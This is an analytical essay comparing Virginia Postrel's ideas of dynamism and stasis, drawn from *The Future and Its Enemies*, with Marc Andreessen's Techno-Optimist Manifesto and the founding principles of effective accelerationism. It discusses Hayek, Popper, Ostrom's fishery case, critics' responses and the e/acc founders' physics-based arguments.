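# Virginia Postrel's dynamism in the Techno-Optimist Manifesto and effective accelerationism

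## What Postrel meant by dynamism and stasis

The American writer Virginia Postrel uses "dynamism" to mean a preference for an open-ended future that people shape through decentralised experiment, competition and criticism. "Stasis" is the opposite preference, for a stable or controlled future, and she calls people who hold it "stasists". She set out both ideas in *The Future and Its Enemies* in November 1998, while she was the editor of Reason, a libertarian monthly. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen included her in the list of "patron saints" in his Techno-Optimist Manifesto, a plea for faster technological growth published on 16 October 2023. The list also includes the founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022 and whose supporters want faster development of technology, above all AI.

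The book grew out of Postrel's reading about environmentalism. Around the twentieth anniversary of Earth Day, in 1990, she read green theorists and noticed how often they described the good society as a steady state, as she said in C-SPAN's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1999). She then wrote an article for The Washington Post predicting that trade and immigration, which at the time mainly concerned specialists and interest groups, would divide politics along a new line. She coined the word "dynamist" for people on her side of that line. She said that most libertarians are dynamists, but so are some people who aren't libertarians.

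In the book's introduction, Postrel defines dynamism more narrowly than ordinary speech does, as "not just change but evolution through variation, feedback, and adaptation". The Khmer Rouge emptied Cambodia's cities to start again at year zero, and few governments have changed a country faster, but on C-SPAN Postrel used them as an example of people pursuing a static utopia. She also warns readers against equating her terms with older pairs such as technophile and technophobe, or optimist and pessimist.

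### Reactionaries, technocrats and their alliances

Postrel divides stasists into reactionaries, who value stability most, and technocrats, who value control most. Reactionaries, such as the British environmentalist Edward Goldsmith, want to bring back a real or imagined past and keep it from changing. Goldsmith marvelled that flint-chipping techniques in the old stone age did not change for some 200,000 years. Technocrats accept change, and often welcome it, as long as someone directs it according to a plan.

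To show that this division explains something, Postrel points to the odd coalitions of the 1990s. In 1994 the conservative commentator Pat Buchanan and the anti-biotechnology activist Jeremy Rifkin signed a joint letter against the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. So did the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the feminist Gloria Steinem and the antifeminist Phyllis Schlafly. Three years later a similar coalition defeated a bill to extend the president's "fast track" authority to negotiate trade deals. In an interview, one of the bill's opponents, a Republican congressman well to the right of his party, cited job-loss figures from Nader's organisation and from a union-funded think tank.

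The same pattern appeared in the debate over immigration. In 1998 members of the Sierra Club, a large American environmental group, voted on whether to call for lower net immigration. The founder of Earth Day supported the measure, which put him on the same side as Buchanan. The measure lost by 60 per cent to 40.

Reactionaries of an earlier generation attacked technocracy itself, but Postrel argues that reactionaries and technocrats now work together partly because both dislike an economy and a culture that nobody is steering. The other reason is practical. Technocrats create systems of permission, such as planning law, environmental impact statements and product reviews, to manage change, and reactionaries then use them to stop change altogether. Supporters of technocracy can also become reactionaries. The followers of Ross Perot, the businessman who ran for president in 1992 and 1996,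 believed that competent experts could run the country, but many turned to Buchanan's nationalism when the experts disappointed them.

These alliances break easily because the partners want different static worlds. Buchanan missed the industrial working class, while the self-described neo-Luddite Kirkpatrick Sale wanted to get rid of industry. According to Postrel, dynamists are fewer, but they can work together without agreeing on what the future should look like.

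It is unclear how much the coalitions prove. People who sign a joint letter against a treaty may not share a view of the future. Postrel notes that unions and industries seeking protection join such campaigns out of ordinary self-interest, and she concedes that the line between her two kinds of stasist is blurry.

The technocrat matters most for any comparison with later champions of technology, since a technocrat may love machines. Postrel's best example is Newt Gingrich, the Republican politician who became Speaker of the House of Representatives in 1995. Writing in 1984, Gingrich both admired the personal computer revolution and worried about it. He found the individual developments striking, but thought that together they made a "kaleidoscope" without a coherent picture, and that societies needed "sweeping dreams" to shape themselves. He wrote favourably about Minitel, a network of terminals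 that the French state telephone company ran from the centre. In Postrel's view, Minitel's rigidity later held back the internet in France.

Gingrich's enthusiasm was real, but he was still a stasist, because he wanted "us" to decide what all those hobbyists, entrepreneurs and customers were building towards. (By 1995 he had grown more sceptical and wanted government to stop designing space shuttles.) Postrel also reads Bill Clinton's campaign promise of a "bridge to the twenty-first century" as stasist, because a bridge connects two known points, experts design it in advance, and nobody can move it afterwards.

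### The argument from dispersed knowledge

Postrel's case against control starts from an argument by Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist whom she called on C-SPAN the most important philosopher of dynamism. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy uses is spread among many people, so no planner can gather it. He compared the market to a telecommunications system that carries this knowledge.

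Postrel says stasists imagine knowledge as a palm tree, with a tall trunk of things everybody knows and a few fronds of detail at the top. She sees it as a spreading elm, which has a shared trunk but is mostly branches. People also can't put much of what they know into words. Postrel said she could only partly explain what makes a good article for her own magazine.

So nobody can reliably pick the successful experiments in advance. No planner would have proposed that Cambodian refugees sell doughnuts, which are not a Cambodian food, yet Cambodian families owned more than 80 per cent of California's doughnut shops when Postrel wrote. One refugee had taken a job in a doughnut shop and seen that the business needed little English or capital. He opened his own shop, and what he had learned spread through his community.

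If foresight is this poor, improvement has to come from trying things, finding their faults and correcting them. Postrel (1998) gives the contact lens as an example in *Why Those With Vision Embrace Imperfection*, a newspaper article she adapted from the book. In the late nineteenth century a Swiss physician, A. Eugen Fick, had glass lenses ground, tested them on rabbits and then wore them himself for two hours, noting the problems. Over the next hundred years, eye specialists and polymer chemists changed the materials, sizes and wetting solutions.

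Postrel admits that this was unsafe. The extended-wear lenses she slept in had given her corneal ulcers, but she doubts that anyone would have developed safer ones if every earlier wearer had waited for them. She is as firm about discarding failures as about trying new things, and quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr's remark that most technological innovations "are duds and deserve to be eliminated".

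Postrel's stress on criticism draws on Karl Popper, a philosopher of science and politics who held that knowledge grows when people put forward bold conjectures and others try hard to refute them. The title of her book echoes Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, and she told C-SPAN that the open society was her subject too. Her two sources, Hayek and Popper, were already close, as both were founding members of the Mont Pelerin Society, a club of classical liberals. Postrel (1999) addressed the society in *After Socialism*, the year after her book came out. She extends Popper's idea from science to commerce and daily life, and wants to protect both criticism by expression, such as a bad review, and criticism by example, such as a rival opening across the street with something better.

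The last step in Postrel's argument is her case against what she calls the "one best way", a phrase from the management theorist Frederick Taylor's doctrines of efficiency. An authority that imposes a single answer on everyone removes the alternatives that might have shown the answer to be wrong. Postrel gives an example in Reason's *The Bonds of Life*, an article she adapted from the book's chapter on rules. In 1966 the London hairdresser Vidal Sassoon moved to New York, where the state would not let him work until he passed a test in finger waving and reverse pincurling, the kind of hairdressing he had spent his career replacing. The regulators thought the test was sensible. They knew less about hair than Sassoon and his customers did, and under the rule they had no way of finding that out until he challenged it.

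Postrel's argument depends on people being able to correct their mistakes, a condition she mentions only in passing. In the introduction, she offers a choice between seeing mistakes as permanent disasters and seeing them as "correctable by-products of experimentation". In her newspaper article, she claims that life in a dynamic society will on the whole be better tomorrow than today, but she qualifies this with "under ordinary circumstances". Contact lenses suit the argument well because a bad design hurts the people who chose to wear it, and the next designer learns from their complaints.

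### Five rules, and a fishery that followed them

None of this amounts to a case for doing without rules. On page 112 of the book, in a passage reproduced by the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2021), Postrel writes that reactionaries want rules that ban change and technocrats want rules that control outcomes, while dynamists look for rules that let people form new bonds and institutions. To find out what such rules have in common she compared systems that learn, among them markets, science, adaptable buildings and computer programs that simulate evolution. In the Reason article she lists five features:

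1. The rules let individuals and groups act on what they themselves know.
2. They apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways. Contract law, for example, deals with a party A and a party B, whoever they are.
3. They allow commitments that are credible, understandable, lasting and enforceable, so that strangers can risk dealing with one another.
4. They protect criticism, competition and feedback, and they shelter nobody from the consequences of a failed experiment.
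5. They provide a framework inside which people can set up more specific rules of their own, which compete with one another.

The general rules should change slowly, if at all, while the specific ones can change fast and be as rigid as their makers like. McDonald's, for example, may insist on identical french fries everywhere because a customer who wants something else can eat elsewhere.

A case that Postrel takes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom makes the list concrete. Ostrom studied how communities manage resources that many people use and nobody owns. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were overfishing their waters, their costs were rising, and quarrels over the best spots sometimes turned violent. The local cooperative spent more than a decade trying out ways to share the spots. Under the system it settled on, each boat gets two turns a year at each spot, and the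 spots are far enough apart that nobody blocks a neighbour's nets. The system kept the peace and preserved the fish stocks.

The fishers were acting on their own knowledge. Ostrom notes that central officials could not have written such rules without posting full-time staff to fish there. The scheme also competed with members' other proposals and with the arrangements of other fisheries. It operated within a wider legal order, since national legislation let cooperatives make such arrangements and the local authorities accepted the list of assignments each year. Postrel draws these connections herself. Finding the features she doesn't mention takes a little more interpretation. The system treats every boat as an interchangeable unit with the same claim on every site, and the list is a commitment that more or less enforces itself, because a captain who takes a good spot out of turn will meet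 the boat that has the right to it.

So a dynamist can approve of a strict limit on who fishes where and when. Postrel cares about how the limit came about and whether people can still revise it. Alanya is admittedly a favorable case for dynamism, because the people who wrote the rules would themselves suffer from bad ones, and the fish lasted through ten years of experiment.

### Is it empty to be for or against change?

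David Gordon, reviewing the book for the Mises Institute, a centre for Austrian economics, thought it began from a foolish question. "Some changes are good, others bad", he wrote in The Mises Review's *Ask a Silly Question* (1999), so he saw no point in asking whether anyone favours change as such.

Postrel gives him some excuse, because her introduction asks readers whether they crave predictability or relish surprise, which sounds like a question about temperament. But her definition of dynamism excludes change for its own sake, and at the end of chapter one she writes that what unites dynamists is "not a specific outcome but an open-ended process". On C-SPAN she complained about readers who thought she was saying that every change is good. She said she wanted people to be free to try things and other people to be free to criticise the results. That position has substance, since someone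 can defend a free press and still dislike most newspapers.

Hayek (1960) had made the same distinction in *Why I Am Not a Conservative*, where he wished for a name for "the party of life", the phrase with which Postrel closes her first chapter. He praised a readiness to let change run its course even when nobody can predict where it will lead. He also wrote that the liberal "certainly does not regard all change as progress", and that we should ask where society should move before asking how fast or how far.

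Gordon's later and better objection is that a technocrat can also favour testing. A central body might fund bold, competing ideas and test them more severely than a market would, and nothing in Popper rules this out. The reply has to come from Hayek, whose argument Gordon accepts. The central body would need to know what was worth trying, then judge the results on behalf of people whose circumstances and tastes it cannot see. It would also be judging its own decisions. Postrel's Reason article quotes the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg's point that investors in a capitalist economy lack the power to stop at least some others from proving them wrong. How much a society loses by choosing its experiments centrally is still an empirical question, because examples such as hairdressers and doughnut shops show the kind of loss but not its size.

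In the Mises Review, Gordon also objects that Postrel never shows that the rate of innovation ought to be as high as possible. That is fair, but her argument doesn't depend on that claim. A process that includes criticism, competition and failure has no target speed, and it will stop some innovations that their makers wanted to speed up. Gordon adds that her objection to reactionaries who use force would apply equally to anyone who forced other people to be more innovative. By her own definitions she would have to agree, since a government that pushed technology at full speed towards a goal it had chosen would be technocratic.

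## What the Techno-Optimist Manifesto shares with the book

The only direct evidence that Andreessen drew on Postrel is her name in a reading list. Andreessen (2023) ends *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* with a list of 56 "patron saints", "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations", and promises that anyone who reads them will become a techno-optimist. Most are economists, inventors and writers, but the list also includes three Twitter accounts and John Galt, the hero of an Ayn Rand novel. Nineteen of the 56 also appear in the main text, mostly beside a quotation or an idea that Andreessen credits to them. Postrel does not appear there, and neither do the words "dynamism" and "stasis". Andreessen calls what he opposes "stagnation".

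No earlier remark by Andreessen about her book has been found. In the mid-2010s he recommended more than 80 books on Twitter over two years. Quartz's list of them includes several authors he later named as patron saints, among them Julian Simon, Deirdre McCloskey and Joel Mokyr, but not Postrel. In January 2024 the economist Tyler Cowen used both of her terms when he asked Andreessen about the roots of "this stasis" and the loss of "dynamism". In *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (Cowen, 2024), Andreessen talked about stagnation, and when Cowen asked for a social thinker who made sense of it all, he chose James Burnham, a theorist of managerial capitalism. These omissions prove little about whether her book influenced him, since people absorb books without mentioning them.

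Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has since issued the manifesto as a book. The firm uses the word "dynamism", but in a different sense from Postrel's. In *The libertarian prophet of the abundance movement, with Virginia Postrel*, Postrel explained to Kabaservice (2025) that the firm's phrase "American dynamism" refers to new technology for national security and law enforcement. She thought military procurement could use more dynamism, but she called this the colloquial sense of the word and distinguished it from her own.

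In the same interview, Postrel named Hayek, the economist Paul Romer and Stewart Brand, who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, among her influences. All three are also on Andreessen's list, so he could have reached similar ideas without her. Robert Tracinski, a pro-market writer who isn't on the list, reported in The Free Market Futurist that he could match every section of the manifesto with at least one of his own articles. He thought Andreessen might have read him, but was more confident that they drew on "many of the same inspirations". Andreessen did list Postrel, however, so he presumably knew her work and thought it supported him.

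### Markets, local knowledge and experts

Andreessen and Postrel agree most closely on markets. Andreessen calls the market economy a "discovery machine" and "an exploratory, evolutionary, adaptive system", which is close to Postrel's definition of dynamism. He adds that a seller who loses buyers must learn or leave the market, and she is just as firm about discarding failures. He also believes in "local knowledge, the people with actual information making decisions". But he credits the argument against central planning to Hayek by name, and Postrel also takes it from Hayek.

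Andreessen states Hayek's point about dispersed knowledge more strongly than Postrel does. He writes that all actual information is "on the edges" and that the centre "knows nothing". Postrel compares knowledge to an elm tree with a shared trunk, and general rules such as contract law seem to belong to that trunk.

The manifesto also opens much like the summary of the book on Postrel's website. The summary starts with intellectuals and politicians who complain that technology enslaves us and consumerism despoils the environment. Andreessen starts by saying "we are told" that technology takes our jobs, ruins the environment and corrupts our children. Many defenders of progress begin this way, so the similarity is weak evidence that Andreessen borrowed from Postrel.

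Both writers also claim to stand outside left and right, but in different senses. Andreessen says techno-optimism has followers on both sides and calls it "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". David Meyer in Fortune (2023) found that implausible and called the manifesto "a political-economic tract". Postrel wanted to redraw the main dividing line in politics, and never claimed to be outside politics herself. She described dynamism to Kabaservice as a form of liberalism that puts learning first, ahead of justice or freedom.

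### Sorting the manifesto's enemies

Much of the section that Andreessen heads "The Enemy" sorts easily into Postrel's two kinds of stasist, but some of it doesn't.

| In Postrel's terms | Entries in "The Enemy" |
| --- | --- |
| Technocrats, who want control | central planning, statism, bureaucracy, social engineering, the "know-it-all credentialed expert worldview" |
| Reactionaries, who want stability | de-growth, "the limits of growth", "blind deference to tradition" |
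| Technocratic tools that reactionaries can use | vetocracy, the Precautionary Principle |
| Neither | corruption, monopolies, cartels, "anti-greatness", Nietzsche's Last Man, "trust and safety", "tech ethics" |

"Vetocracy" means a system in which many parties can each block a project. Postrel told Kabaservice that she treats it as a huge problem in her book, where she took the idea from the journalist Jonathan Rauch and the economist Mancur Olson.

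Some of the entries that fit neither category are faults of character. Andreessen quotes at length Nietzsche's description of the Last Man, a comfortable creature who has stopped striving. Postrel does not object to comfort. Her stasists can be tireless, as Buchanan and Nader were, and a dynamist may want a quiet life. She told Powell in an interview in *Can Liberalism Make Peace Between the Future and Its Enemies?* that dynamist rules let people make commitments, such as marrying or putting down roots in a town. Such people become stasists only when they try to stop their neighbours from building.

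Others are often practices that private companies choose to adopt. "Trust and safety" is the industry's name for keeping abuse off an online service, and "ESG" stands for the environmental, social and governance standards some investors use to pick shares. Postrel would call it technocracy if governments imposed such standards, but when a company adopts them and its customers can leave, they are the same kind of thing as McDonald's rules for its french fries. A dynamist may think the standards are foolish and still want people to be free to try them.

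Postrel also differs from Andreessen in seeing technocrats as possible allies. She told Kabaservice that they are at least a plurality, and that whether dynamism prospers depends on whom they side with. In the late 1990s many centre-left technocrats sided with dynamists over the internet, which she thinks is why it could develop so freely. In 2025 she described Ezra Klein as a possible ally. Klein, the co-author of *Abundance*, which urges progressives to build more, had read her book and told her that he was a technocrat.

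### Acceleration, growth and a thousand reactors

Andreessen differs most from Postrel when he goes from defending a process to wanting a particular result. He defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Its purpose is to fulfil the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", the idea that each technological advance helps produce the next, so advances come faster and faster.

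Postrel also wants acceleration if it only means removing rules that forbid experiments. But if the aim is speed itself, a bad review or a withdrawn product counts as a setback, while Postrel sees both as part of how improvement happens.

Andreessen's views on energy illustrate the difference. He writes that President Nixon was right in 1973 to call for 1,000 nuclear power plants by the year 2000. He also wants to raise everyone to the energy consumption "we have", then multiply it by 1,000. A president's plan that fixes the number of reactors and the date is technocratic, even if the president likes technology. Andreessen repeated the call for 1,000 plants to Cowen, suggesting half in jest that the government give Koch Industries the contract for all of them.

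Postrel has criticised this habit in others. She complained to Kabaservice that Klein and his co-author took it for granted that California should have high-speed rail. Andreessen could reply that regulators, not customers, stopped nuclear power, so nobody knows how many reactors a free market would have built. That is a good dynamist argument for letting power companies build, but it doesn't justify choosing the number 1,000.

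Andreessen also has a measure of success that Postrel lacks. He writes that "growth is progress" and that "everything good is downstream of growth", and he told Cowen to watch productivity and economic growth. Postrel likes growth too, and says that more is better than less. But she took from the engineer Henry Petroski the idea that once we have a thing, we see its flaws and want to fix them. What counts as an improvement then depends on what people were complaining about, and it can easily fail to show up in growth statistics, since a contact lens that doesn't hurt may cost the same as one that does.

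Andreessen shows the same confidence in what he calls the "techno-capital machine", in which markets and technology drive each other's growth. He credits the phrase to the British philosopher Nick Land. Postrel also sees markets as an order that nobody designed, in which new ideas build on old ones. But her promise of a better tomorrow was more guarded than Andreessen's claims that the machine "never ends", that it spirals "continuously upward", and that the best ideas win in it.

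Andreessen is sometimes as cautious as Postrel. In another passage he denies being a utopian and sides with the economist Thomas Sowell's "Constrained Vision", which means taking people as they are and testing ideas empirically. But testing ideas empirically seems incompatible with knowing beforehand that the spiral will go on forever.

### Marinetti, and Postrel's response

Postrel reposted the manifesto and later recommended a reply to it. In the later post, she called manifestos "more vigorous than rigorous" and said that, like glamour, they inspire partly by leaving out details and difficulties. (The summary on her website calls her book "a vigorous manifesto".) She added that when she first shared Andreessen's text, she had considered objecting to one of his patron saints, Filippo Tommaso Marinetti.

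Marinetti was the Italian poet who founded Futurism in 1909 and co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto ten years later. Andreessen also adapts his words, crediting them only to "a manifesto of a different time and place". He writes that technology must be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". According to Artefacts of Writing's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto revisited* (2025), this passage comes from the seventh maxim of Marinetti's 1909 manifesto, with "technology" in place of "poetry". Nearby, Andreessen writes "We are not victims, we are conquerors" and calls humans the "apex predator".

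Postrel thought the Futurists were better artists than thinkers. Marinetti had called for war for its own sake and for the destruction of museums, which hold the things she loves most. She saw him as an extreme case of the modernist rage for destroying what came before instead of building on it.

Her objection follows from her idea of dynamism. She told Kabaservice that dynamism differs from modernist ideas of progress because it assumes people want to keep parts of the past. Her example was the traditional dress of Maya women in Guatemala, who now mix styles from different villages and combine machine-made clothes with hand-loomed ones. The result still looks distinctively Maya.

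Andreessen seems to have taken Marinetti's tone but little of his programme. His enemy in that passage is the unknown, not museums or other nations. He writes elsewhere that "we owe the past, and the future", and he praises markets for diverting people who would otherwise raise armies. Still, the tone fits poorly with trial and error, because the experimenter has to give way when an experiment fails.

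Postrel recommended the reply by Jason Kuznicki, editor in chief of the technology policy group TechFreedom, titled "The Future's Going to Break Your Heart (and why that's a good thing)". Powell (2023), in *The Future is a Conversation*, summarizes Kuznicki's argument that nobody can plan, dictate or demand the future in advance, because it emerges from bargaining among everyone with a stake in it.

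"Everyone" has to include many of the people whose ideas Andreessen lists as enemies. Kuznicki was therefore criticising the manifesto on grounds that Postrel shares. She called his reply thoughtful, though she did not necessarily agree with all of it.

### Immigration

Andreessen also covers fewer subjects than Postrel, who wrote about machines, films, fashion, fisheries, trade and immigration. He defends trade but never mentions immigration. He comes closest when he writes that a "virtual United Nations of talent" builds technology and that anyone with a cheap laptop can join in. Because this group is virtual, he doesn't have to say whether its members may move to another country.

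Postrel has since made immigration part of her explanation of why people turn against technology. *Why the Anti-Promethean Backlash?* (Postrel, 2025) takes its title from the writer Brink Lindsey's term for a broad cultural turn away from technologies that extend human mastery over the physical world. Postrel dates this turn to around 1970. Lindsey offers two explanations, both related to wealth: people cared more about self-expression as they grew more secure, and they had more to lose as they acquired more.

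Postrel doubts that this accounts for the timing, since Americans were already prosperous in 1950. She suggests instead that Americans born from the late 1920s onward became complacent because they grew up during four decades of restricted immigration, among fewer people looking for another chance. The immigrant share of the American population reached its lowest point in 1970, the year of the first Earth Day. Migration within the country had declined too.

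She presents this as a hypothesis, and it needs more support. One pair of matching dates in one country cannot separate the effect of immigration from the effects of everything else that changed between 1930 and 1970. Comparing that country with rich countries that had more immigration at the time would be a better test.

Andreessen dates the trouble to about the same time but blames a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" and "zombie ideas", many of which he traces to Communism. His remedy is to talk people out of these ideas. If Postrel is right, admitting more immigrants might do more good than persuasion.

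### Whether the manifesto leaves room for critics

The political scientist Henry Farrell is surprised that Andreessen claims Hayek as an influence. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, recalls that Hayek attacked the "religion of the engineers", his name for the belief among followers of the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon that an elite could remake society on rational lines.

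Farrell compares a Saint-Simonian passage about humanity's destiny to "exploit and modify external nature" with Andreessen's boast that the lightning works for us. He grants that the Saint-Simonian religion glorified the state, while Andreessen's glorifies markets. He also grants that Hayek gave rich elites a leading part in progress, which suits company founders. But he thinks both religions use a grand vision to dismiss disagreement, and treat anyone who opposes a small elite as an enemy of progress.

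The difference between states and markets matters more than Farrell allows, because a state can impose one design on everybody and a company in a competitive market can't. Postrel made her own version of Farrell's criticism in her interview with Powell. She said the success of firms such as U.S. Steel in the early twentieth century persuaded people that engineers could run a whole society the same way, and she mentioned the economist Thorstein Veblen, who contrasted good engineers with bad financiers. Andreessen, a venture capitalist who funds start-ups to challenge big incumbents, is not much like Veblen. Farrell's charge fits him better when he specifies the number of reactors.

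The economist Joshua Gans makes an objection that is harder to answer. He argues that technology improves because people confront what is wrong with it. His example is the web browser, which Andreessen himself helped to invent. The internet had existed for decades, but it was clunky to use until people who thought it was not good enough built the browser. Gans concludes that a society made up entirely of techno-optimists could well be one of "technological frustration".

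Gans's argument is very close to Postrel's view of criticism, which her rules for a dynamic society protect. But the makers of the browser wanted the internet to succeed, so their example shows only the value of dissatisfied builders, and Gans extends the point to people who are pessimistic about a technology's prospects. Postrel's argument can fill this gap. If nobody can tell in advance which experiment will succeed, nobody can tell which complaint will be useful either, so the pessimists' complaints need the same protection as the builders'.

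Andreessen can cite his own text in his defence. He declares his belief in "free thought, free speech, and free inquiry", lists speech control among his enemies, and says that those enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He also quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who preferred questions that can't be answered to answers that can't be questioned. On this reading, he wants to argue with pessimists rather than silence them, which is consistent with Postrel's support for argument.

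Tracinski, in The Free Market Futurist, defends the manifesto as the start of a discussion that could unite several schools of thought in one movement for progress. He calls it "terrific" but says that it needed an editor and that Andreessen shouldn't have conflated ambition with aggression.

Both defences are fair but incomplete. Andreessen opens by calling the case against technology "lies". Towards the end he says that people who hold these ideas suffer from *ressentiment*, a bitterness that gives them mistaken values, and he promises to explain that their fears are unwarranted. Someone who has already decided that the critics are unwell has little reason to check whether they have found a fault.

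Postrel's rules don't require anyone to listen to critics. She relies on competitors and customers to punish those who don't, which works better for a web browser than for a product that harms people who never chose to use it.

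## What effective accelerationism shares with the book

Andreessen's link to e/acc is better documented than his link to Postrel. In March 2023, seven months before he published the manifesto, he joined the movement's founders for a long public conversation on Twitter. One was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who posted as "Beff Jezos". After his real name came out, Fortune (2023) reported that he had worked on quantum computing at Google. The other founder posted as "bayeslord" and was still anonymous at the end of 2023.

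In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, a rough transcript of a conversation with Andreessen, the founders describe starting out in late-night audio chats with five to twenty people. They bonded over making fun of AI safety and of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A friend came up with "e/acc" as a joke on the altruists' name. More seriously, bayeslord did not want to live under worldwide surveillance or a world government, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had discussed in a 2019 paper as ways to protect civilisation from dangerous inventions. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Verdon announced e/acc in May 2022 in a tweet that he has since admitted was partly a joke.

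Andreessen wasn't sure he was a full effective accelerationist, but he called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist". He said most accelerationists wanted to speed things up in order to break them, whereas he wanted more technology and growth because he thought stagnation had been the main problem since the 1970s. When he asked whether that was e/acc, Verdon said it was. Andreessen then attacked the precautionary principle, compared AI safety theorists with communist intellectuals, and summarised Nick Land's idea that companies are a crude form of AI. The precautionary principle, communism and Land all reappear in the manifesto. Andreessen seems to have brought most of these ideas to the conversation, so he may not have got them from e/acc. Nobody in the conversation mentioned Postrel or Hayek.

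### From heat to capitalism

The founders set out their reasoning in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that begins with physics. Free energy is energy that can still do work, such as the energy in sunlight or food. Entropy roughly measures how far energy has spread into forms that can't do work. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter with a steady supply of outside energy tends to rearrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of it, a process called dissipative adaptation. The founders conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns more of it into entropy.

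Living things are good at producing heat. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, recorded in December 2023, Verdon points out that a person produces far more than a rock of similar mass. Things that copy themselves produce even more, so the founders treat evolution as a special case of the same principle. Intelligence is a faster version of it, because an animal that notices patterns can find resources without waiting for its species to evolve.

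The founders then extend the argument to groups. They call companies and states "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, which under capitalism tend to go to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole. They conclude that capitalism is a form of intelligence, an idea they credit to Land.

They argue that anyone who tries to run such a system from the top has to use a crude model that captures only the first one or two rounds of consequences. The information they receive is incomplete, and it gets worse as it passes up the hierarchy. The system is also chaotic, so small errors grow. Total surveillance wouldn't solve the problem, because the planners would still have to fit what they saw into models a human can understand. If the people at the top are corrupt, the damage spreads to everything below them. Controllers usually respond by suppressing variety, which makes the system easier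 to steer but worse at adapting.

This resembles the argument Postrel took from Hayek, but it rests on noise and chaos rather than on what people know, and most of it would apply to a system with no people in it. It also seems to allow that a planner with a much better machine could succeed. Verdon rejected that idea when Fridman raised it. He said that if all 10,000 employees of a company reported to one chief executive, even an AI in that job would struggle to combine what they told it. He thinks layers of local control work better.

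### Fisher's theorem, and what counts as fit

To show that variety helps, the founders use a theorem by Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist. In their version, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, which measures how widely its members differ. When a population reproduces in separate rounds and offspring resemble their parents exactly, the rule is:

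gain in average fitness = variance in fitness ÷ average fitness

Suppose that three variants are equally common and leave 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 copies of themselves per round, an average of 1.0. After one round they make up a sixth, a third and a half of the population, and the average has risen to about 1.17. With rates of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, it would have risen to only about 1.007. The first set of rates is spread five times as widely, so its variance and the resulting gain in the average are both 25 times as large.

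Selection also uses up the variety it depends on. After a second round, the first population's average is about 1.29, a smaller gain than before. It cannot pass 1.5, the fitness of the best variant, unless a new variant appears. The founders therefore have good reason to welcome newcomers and worry about monopolies.

But fitness here means only the number of copies a variant leaves. If the variants were phone apps and fitness were the number of new users each user brought in, the arithmetic would be the same whether the winning app taught languages or kept people up all night gambling.

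Verdon knows that something can succeed without being valuable. He complained to Fridman about people who scroll TikTok forever, feeling good in the short term while they decay, yet TikTok won its audience in a competitive market. He answers that such habits lose out over longer periods, which may be true but doesn't follow from Fisher's theorem.

An example Verdon gave Andreessen has the same gap. In the diyhpl.us transcript, he says American states each tried their own Covid policy, and so found the best trade-off between calming worried people and protecting the economy much faster than China, which used one policy for the whole country. He gives no figures. Even if he was right, somebody had to decide what counted as a good trade-off before anyone could tell which state had found it.

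### Where the founders agree with Postrel

Some of the founders' language closely resembles Postrel's. They oppose "technocratic control", defend the "freedom to experiment", and warn that keeping civilisation in "a static equilibrium" would lead to catastrophe. They also like the "network state", the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan's proposal for online communities that acquire land and govern themselves. In the *Notes* they imagine an archipelago of these states competing for members under different rules, an idea close to the last of Postrel's five rules.

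Verdon also shares Postrel's wish to move beyond left and right. He described e/acc to Fridman as "up versus down". The New Atlantis reports that supporters in an informal Twitter poll split roughly evenly between left and right. Unlike Postrel, though, Verdon divides people by how large they want civilisation to become.

The founders have been less keen than Postrel on exposing their own ideas to criticism. bayeslord told Andreessen that they had left their principles hard to pin down mainly because they were busy, and that this turned out to give opponents less to attack. Verdon told Fridman that he had used jokes as camouflage because it is very hard to argue with a cartoon frog, but he added that the movement had grown large enough for serious debates.

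### A destination, and who reaches it

Postrel's future has no destination, but the founders' future tends towards a "technocapital singularity", which they describe as the limit of the whole process of adaptation. They write that e/acc is about "having faith" in that process and following the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations. Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by energy use. A Type I civilisation uses as much energy as its planet receives from its star, Type II uses the star's whole output, and Type III uses a galaxy's.

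The founders aren't technocrats in Postrel's sense, because no committee chose their goal and none is supposed to direct the work toward it. But they aren't quite dynamists either, because they defend experiments as the fastest way to reach a future they have already described, whereas Postrel defends experiments because nobody knows where they will lead.

Two of Verdon's claims about prediction are hard to reconcile. He told Fridman that the future is too chaotic for anyone to estimate the chance that AI will kill most people. He also said that the laws of physics make a "better and grander" future statistically likely. He could reply that physicists often predict averages when they can't predict details, as with gases. That might support a forecast of greater energy use, but not of a "better" future, because "better" isn't a physical quantity.

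Postrel starts from individuals, so she leaves it to the wearer to judge a contact lens. The founders of effective accelerationism start from civilisation and value its parts for what they add to it. Verdon told Fridman that companies, empires and people must all die at some point so that the system keeps adapting. He added that he didn't think he was an optimum that needed to stick around, though he would still like people to live longer. Postrel also wants failed firms to close, but her reason is that people can then have something better. Verdon sounds more like her when he urges engineers to leave large bureaucracies and start companies.

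The sharpest difference is over whether those people have to be human. In the *Notes* the founders declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life, and Verdon thinks that consciousness will have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars. The founders dismiss the worry that our successors might be intelligent but feel nothing. They write that such "zombies" would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, but give no evidence for this.

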